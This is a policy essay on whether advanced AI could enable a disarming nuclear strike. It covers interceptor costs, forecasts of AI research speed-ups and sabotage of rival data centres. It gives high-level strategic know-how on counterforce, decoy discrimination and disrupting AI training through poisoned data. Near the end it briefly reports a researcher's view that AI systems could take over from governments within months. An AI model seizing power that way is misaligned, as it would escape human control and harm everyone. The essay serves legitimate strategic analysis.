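Nobody could rehearse the whole attack, though parts of it are easier to practise than Winter-Levy and Lalwani suggest. American analysts could have an AI system predict where a launcher will be the next day, check the prediction with another satellite, and repeat this for years. That would test the system only on launchers they already knew about, so it would not reveal a launcher that no sensor had ever detected.

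Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. To act on this, the president would have to order an attack with hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. If the president thought there was a 5 percent chance of an undiscovered mistake, the risk would exceed the 2 percent limit, whatever certainty the system reported. Horowitz (2026) describes "trust gaps", periods when people's trust in a technology lags behind what it can do, so this doubt might persist even after the system became reliable. The doubt would protect China less in a crisis, when a president who feared a Chinese first strike might accept a much larger risk.

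Winter-Levy and Lalwani also argue that technological superiority does not guarantee political control. The United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, and it lost to the Taliban after two decades of war. Afghanistan is a weak comparison because American forces overthrew the Taliban government quickly and then failed to build a lasting replacement. A state that had disarmed China would not have to govern China to dictate what happened to Taiwan.

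### What they concede about very fast progress

In the interview, Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage and how fast the threatened states adapt. If they adapt too slowly to keep up, there is a dangerous period in which a disarming strike might work. This could happen because AI improves extremely fast, or because a government takes too long to react to ordinary progress.

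He is most concerned about advances that nobody else can see. Rivals would notice if the United States filled the ocean with sensors or launched thousands of interceptors, but they might not if it found a much better way to analyse the satellite pictures and radio signals it already collects.

Winter-Levy expects some obstacles to remain even if AI goes from below human ability to far above it within months. AI systems would still have to obey the laws of physics, and armed forces would need time to test new methods and change their plans. But Lalwani says such a rapid advance "could really change the calculus", and they advise governments to prepare for it even if it seems unlikely. Their forecast that deterrence will last therefore applies to fairly gradual progress.

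### The case that a lead in AI could defeat deterrence

Pimpale thinks the main obstacle to a disarming strike has always been cost. He predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the design and engineering work on military hardware and make it about ten times cheaper to develop and produce. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford satellites to find mobile launchers, underwater drones to follow submarines, and interceptors to shoot down any missiles that survived the strike.

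He gives an example of how this could reverse the cost-exchange ratio. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defence loses an arms race. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million for each missile, the defence wins.

Pimpale's longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, describes how such a strike might work. Like the one Lieber and Press modelled in 2006, it would come without warning in peacetime. Missiles fired from submarines near the rival's coast would arrive in under ten minutes. Accurate weapons with small warheads might keep deaths in the tens of thousands, which could make a president more willing to consider the strike. Pimpale thinks only the United States and China could attempt it.

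In this plan, missile defence makes up for failures in every other part of the attack. A submarine that escaped would not ruin the attack if interceptors could stop its missiles. To distinguish warheads from decoys, Pimpale suggests using a laser pulse to vaporise a little of the surface of each object in space. The vapour would push a light balloon off course but would hardly move a heavy warhead, so the interceptors could ignore the balloons. American researchers explored such methods in the 1980s but never deployed one.

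The plan is weakest against submarines. Pimpale relies on radar satellites to detect their wakes and lasers to search below the surface, but the engineering studies found both methods unreliable against a slow, deep submarine. He expects AI to produce underwater drones that can follow submarines once satellites have found them, but cheaper drones would still need a way to communicate quietly over long distances.

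### How much cheaper?

Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show how much of the cost AI could remove. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 or 22 percent. If AI did all of this work at no cost, the companies would still pay for production, which makes up 31 to 51 percent of their spending, so their total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For costs to fall tenfold, AI would also have to remove between two-thirds and four-fifths of the production costs.

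Pimpale replies that the price of components also includes a lot of intellectual work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But much of that price is due to low sales volumes. Mass production would reduce it even without advanced AI, so AI would account for only part of the saving.

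He estimates that 100,000 interceptors in orbit would cost about $20 billion. This assumes that each weighs a tonne and costs $100,000 to make, and that launch prices fall to $100 per kilogram. The table shows how the total changes at higher prices, using his figure for today's launch price on SpaceX's Falcon 9 and the $1.3 million interceptor that Stein and colleagues considered unrealistically cheap. The last column assumes that a fifth of the interceptors need replacing each year, as Stein and colleagues estimated.

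| Launch price per kg | Price of each interceptor | Cost of 100,000 in orbit | Yearly replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100,000 | $20 billion | $4 billion |
| $100 | $1.3 million | $140 billion | $28 billion |
| $1,600 | $100,000 | $170 billion | $34 billion |
| $1,600 | $1.3 million | $290 billion | $58 billion |

Pimpale is right that the total price doesn't necessarily rule out the system. The United States spends more than $800 billion a year on defence, so it could probably afford even the last row of the table if it wanted the system badly enough.

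The cost-exchange ratio is a harder test. Pimpale assumes that the leader needs 10,000 interceptors in orbit for each missile the rival fires from the same place. At his prices, including launch, stopping each extra missile would cost the leader $2 billion. His fleet of 100,000 interceptors could stop ten missiles fired together, but a Russian Borei submarine carries 16. If the submarine fired slowly, some fresh interceptors would move into range between launches. For China's slow-burning silo missiles, the method of Stein and colleagues gives a much lower requirement of about 270 interceptors, or $54 million, per missile. Faster-burning missiles would raise the cost to about $280 million each.

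These figures alone favour the country that builds missiles, but the leader would need to stop only the missiles that survived its first strike. If the strike destroyed 95 percent of them, the rival would have to build 20 missiles for one more to survive, which would cost $1 billion at a hypothetical $50 million each. A large lead in AI could therefore shift the cost advantage to the leader for missiles in silos. The rival would do better to send another submarine to sea, which could add a dozen surviving missiles at once.

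### Factories, rockets and tests

Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors would weigh 100,000 tonnes. A rocket carrying 100 tonnes per flight would need 1,000 flights to launch them, or nearly one a day for three years. SpaceX began launching Starlink satellites in 2019 and now has roughly 10,000 in orbit. Pimpale allows only three to five years to build a fleet ten times as large.

His forecast does not depend on better robots, so people would still do much of the factory work. He admits much of the knowledge needed for mass production is practical know-how that AI may not be able to replace. If robots also improved quickly, this objection would weaken.

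Tests would also take time. Suppose a ten-year weapons programme spends six years on thinking and design and four on building and testing. Even if AI did the thinking and design instantly, the programme would still take four years. AI could shorten the tests by running better simulations, but a simulation of a Chinese warhead is only as accurate as the modellers' understanding of the real one.

The rival would probably have advanced AI too. In his longer essay, Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months and notes that new methods have spread quickly between AI companies. China could use its own AI to lower the cost of missiles and decoys. Russia has almost no AI industry, and Pimpale expects it to rely on openly available models several years behind the best. He may be overestimating that gap, since Chinese companies release capable models that anyone can use. But Russia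 would still depend on other countries for the chips to run them.

### How long the lead lasts

Winter-Levy and Lalwani reach different conclusions from Pimpale, but all three think that AI could help an attacker, that rivals would respond and that speed matters. They disagree mainly about whether a leader could build and field its new weapons before its rivals caught up or found a way to counter them.

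The dangerous period lasts for the time the rival takes to notice and respond, minus the time the leader takes to field its new capability, both counted from the day the leader starts work. The figures in the table are invented.

| New capability | Leader fields it after | Rival notices after | Rival's response takes | Dangerous period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptors, against an alert rival | 48 months | 12 months | 24 months | None |
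| Interceptors, against a slow rival | 36 months | 24 months | 36 months | 24 months |
| Secret software for finding launchers | 6 months | 24 months | 6 months | 24 months |
| The same software, when the rival has already improved its hiding | 6 months | Not needed | Already done | None |

Secret software could give the leader a long-lasting advantage because it needs little construction. But it can only use what sensors detect, and it cannot stop a missile. The satellites and interceptors in Pimpale's plan would add much more, but other countries would see them going up. He suggests that a country could hide some of the work, for example by disguising weapons in orbit as a data centre, though hiding 100,000 interceptors would be much harder.

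Pimpale expects the leader to keep answering the rival's countermeasures faster than the rival can invent them. This is plausible for software, which the leader can change in days, but less plausible for hardware. The rival might only need to park its trucks somewhere else, while the leader had to launch another thousand satellites.

### What the latest evidence adds

The most recent evidence on the speed of AI research is an 11-week study of the AI company Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The measure combines scores from many tests, most of them with clear goals and checkable answers. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the figure ranges from 1.1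 to 2.9.

METR guessed that AI now accounted for about 80 percent of the extra speed, which would mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. It judged that faster growth in computing power could not explain the change, but the published report does not include the evidence for this.

In response, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its predicted dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean an AI that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

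These dates have moved a lot this year. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for AI that could replace human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only a slight further change. The large shift in November came less than three months later and was based mainly on METR's report. Forecasts this unstable are a poor basis for precise planning, but all three updates moved the dates earlier.

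Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI systems taking over within 6 to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Many others remain sceptical. If AI systems did take power from governments, the nuclear balance between those governments would no longer be the main problem.

METR's finding makes a very fast advance in AI seem more likely than it did when Winter-Levy and Lalwani gave their interview, and suggests that the AI in Pimpale's forecast could arrive early. If it arrived in 2028 and construction took three to five years, the interceptors would be ready between 2031 and 2033.

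But METR measured progress in AI, not in building rockets, and nobody has yet shown that AI can speed up building military hardware as much as it appears to be speeding up AI research. At 1.9 times the old speed, a seven-month lead equals about 13 months of progress at the old speed, which is still much less than three to five years. The lead could grow if better AI helped the leading country improve its AI faster, and it could shrink if rivals copied the methods or stole the models.

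### If deterrence survives, what does the leader gain?

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that if nuclear deterrence survives, no country will rule the world by being the first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people. If deterrence fails, the paper argues, every country will be in danger, because states that fear being disarmed will take desperate measures to keep their ability to retaliate.

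It is unclear whether much more capable AI could overcome secure second-strike forces. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligent AI could find a rival's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear weapons are simple, old technology. The weapons are not connected to a network that an attacker could hack, although the systems that carry launch orders may be more vulnerable.

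Even if deterrence survives, some forecasters expect the country leading in AI to become much stronger in wars that do not threaten a nuclear rival's territory. If the United States lost the AI race to China, it could still deter an invasion of its homeland, but it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Similarly, Russia could not credibly threaten nuclear war to stop NATO from bombing Serbia.

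*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is more pessimistic. It argues that nuclear weapons would only buy a country time to improve its AI and build new ways to retaliate. China could probably use that time well because it has its own AI industry. Russia could not, and might become so poor compared with the leaders that it collapsed politically, as the Soviet Union did. A leading country might also avoid nuclear retaliation by making many small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war.

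North Korea is a strong counterexample. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea have a combined economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet have little power to make it give up anything it cares about. North Korea does receive food and fuel from China, and a Russia without allies might fare worse. But the United States could not dictate to Russia even after the Soviet Union collapsed, and Russia kept its nuclear weapons.

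A series of small demands would also be hard to control. The essay acknowledges that a leader might tolerate a great deal and then react violently to something minor. An AI system could try to predict that reaction, but one wrong prediction could start a nuclear war.

In the discussion below the essay, its author suggests that a government might care less about losing its cities if machines did most of the work and leaders were safe from attack. Leaders would then have less to lose from retaliation and would accept more risk. The author expects this more from authoritarian governments than from democracies, whose leaders would probably still want near-certainty before attacking.

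### The danger of belief alone

In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), Geist and his RAND colleague Andrew Lohn argued that a state can become dangerous without losing its second strike. They concluded that the effect of AI on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what rivals believe it can do as on what it can really do. The study looked ahead to 2040, as Calabria notes in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit* (2026). Horowitz makes a related argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, that the risks governments accept depend on both actual progress in AI and beliefs about that progress.

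A government that feared its weapons were vulnerable could enlarge its arsenal, but this takes years and may alarm its rivals. It could change its procedures more quickly, either by adopting launch on warning or by letting the crews of mobile launchers decide when to fire, so that they need not rely on radio messages an enemy could intercept or block. Winter-Levy and Lalwani warn that such changes would make accidental launches more likely, especially in countries with less money and experience, such as India and Pakistan.

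Launch on warning can look sensible to a frightened government even when it makes war more likely. Suppose Russian planners believe there is a 1 percent chance each year of an American disarming strike. Suppose also that launch on warning would deter the strike but add a 0.5 percent yearly chance of war by mistake. The planners would then think the policy halves the yearly risk of nuclear war. If the real chance of a strike is only 0.1 percent, the policy makes nuclear war five times as likely.

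Goldstein and Salib describe more extreme measures. A country might build a system that launches its weapons automatically unless someone regularly sends it a coded message to wait. Or it might hide a large stockpile in a remote part of its own territory and threaten to explode it, hoping the effect on the climate would deter everyone. No missile defence could stop that, but the country would be threatening to destroy itself and many uninvolved countries.

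Kimball (2026) reports in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are already improving their arsenals to fill gaps they see in their deterrents. Much of this work began because of older worries, but AI could add to those worries well before anyone builds the weapons in Pimpale's forecast.

### Attacking a rival's AI

A country that expected to fall behind might try to slow its rival's AI instead of protecting its own missiles. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of such sabotage as a deterrent, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". As IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises the argument, great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone develops superintelligence.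 They will therefore stop the rival by hacking its data centres, or by physically attacking them and their power supplies. If each country knows this, none should race for dominance.

Sabotage is feasible because training a large model takes months and engineers may struggle to work out why it went badly. According to Pimpale's longer essay, an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance apparently disrupted colleagues' training runs for months in 2024. A government could also plant misleading data or damage chips through their control software. Pimpale thinks a combination of such attacks might delay the leader by several months. The leader would still make progress, but it could lose most of a seven-month lead.

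Physical attacks would be far more dangerous. Many American data centres are in northern Virginia, close to Washington. If China fired conventional missiles at them, American radar operators could not tell whether the warheads were nuclear, and the strike might look like an attempt to kill the president. The strike might also come too late, because destroying a data centre hinders training new models much more than using existing ones, which can run elsewhere.

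The threat would also require a government to know when its rival was getting close to superintelligence. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic with the company's cooperation and could still only guess at how much AI was speeding up the work. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recommends careful use of Cold War nuclear theory as a guide to AI, but the comparison is misleading here because an improvement in a rival's AI is not an unmistakable reason to retaliate, as a nuclear explosion is.

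The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that deterrence could not stop an AI race, because governments would consider defeat worse than a high chance of catastrophe. This follows only if the winner can take away the loser's sovereignty. A country that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after losing would have less to fear from defeat, and so less reason to race recklessly or attack its rival's data centres.

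Geist's view that AI may help the side hiding its nuclear forces is another reason to doubt that a preventive attack is necessary. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts this view with the proposal by Hendrycks and his co-authors. If Geist is right, a government that bombed its rival's data centres to save its deterrent would have risked nuclear war to prevent a loss that would not have happened anyway.

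A treaty would be safer than sabotage. Pimpale suggests that one could limit satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research, but he expects the leader to demand major concessions for giving up an advantage it thinks will grow. The weaker side would also need assurance that the leader would not break the treaty later. He suggests, among other options, that the leader place older missile designs or AI models in escrow, to be released to the weaker side if the leader cheated. The weaker side would have a better chance of getting such terms while it could still retaliate.
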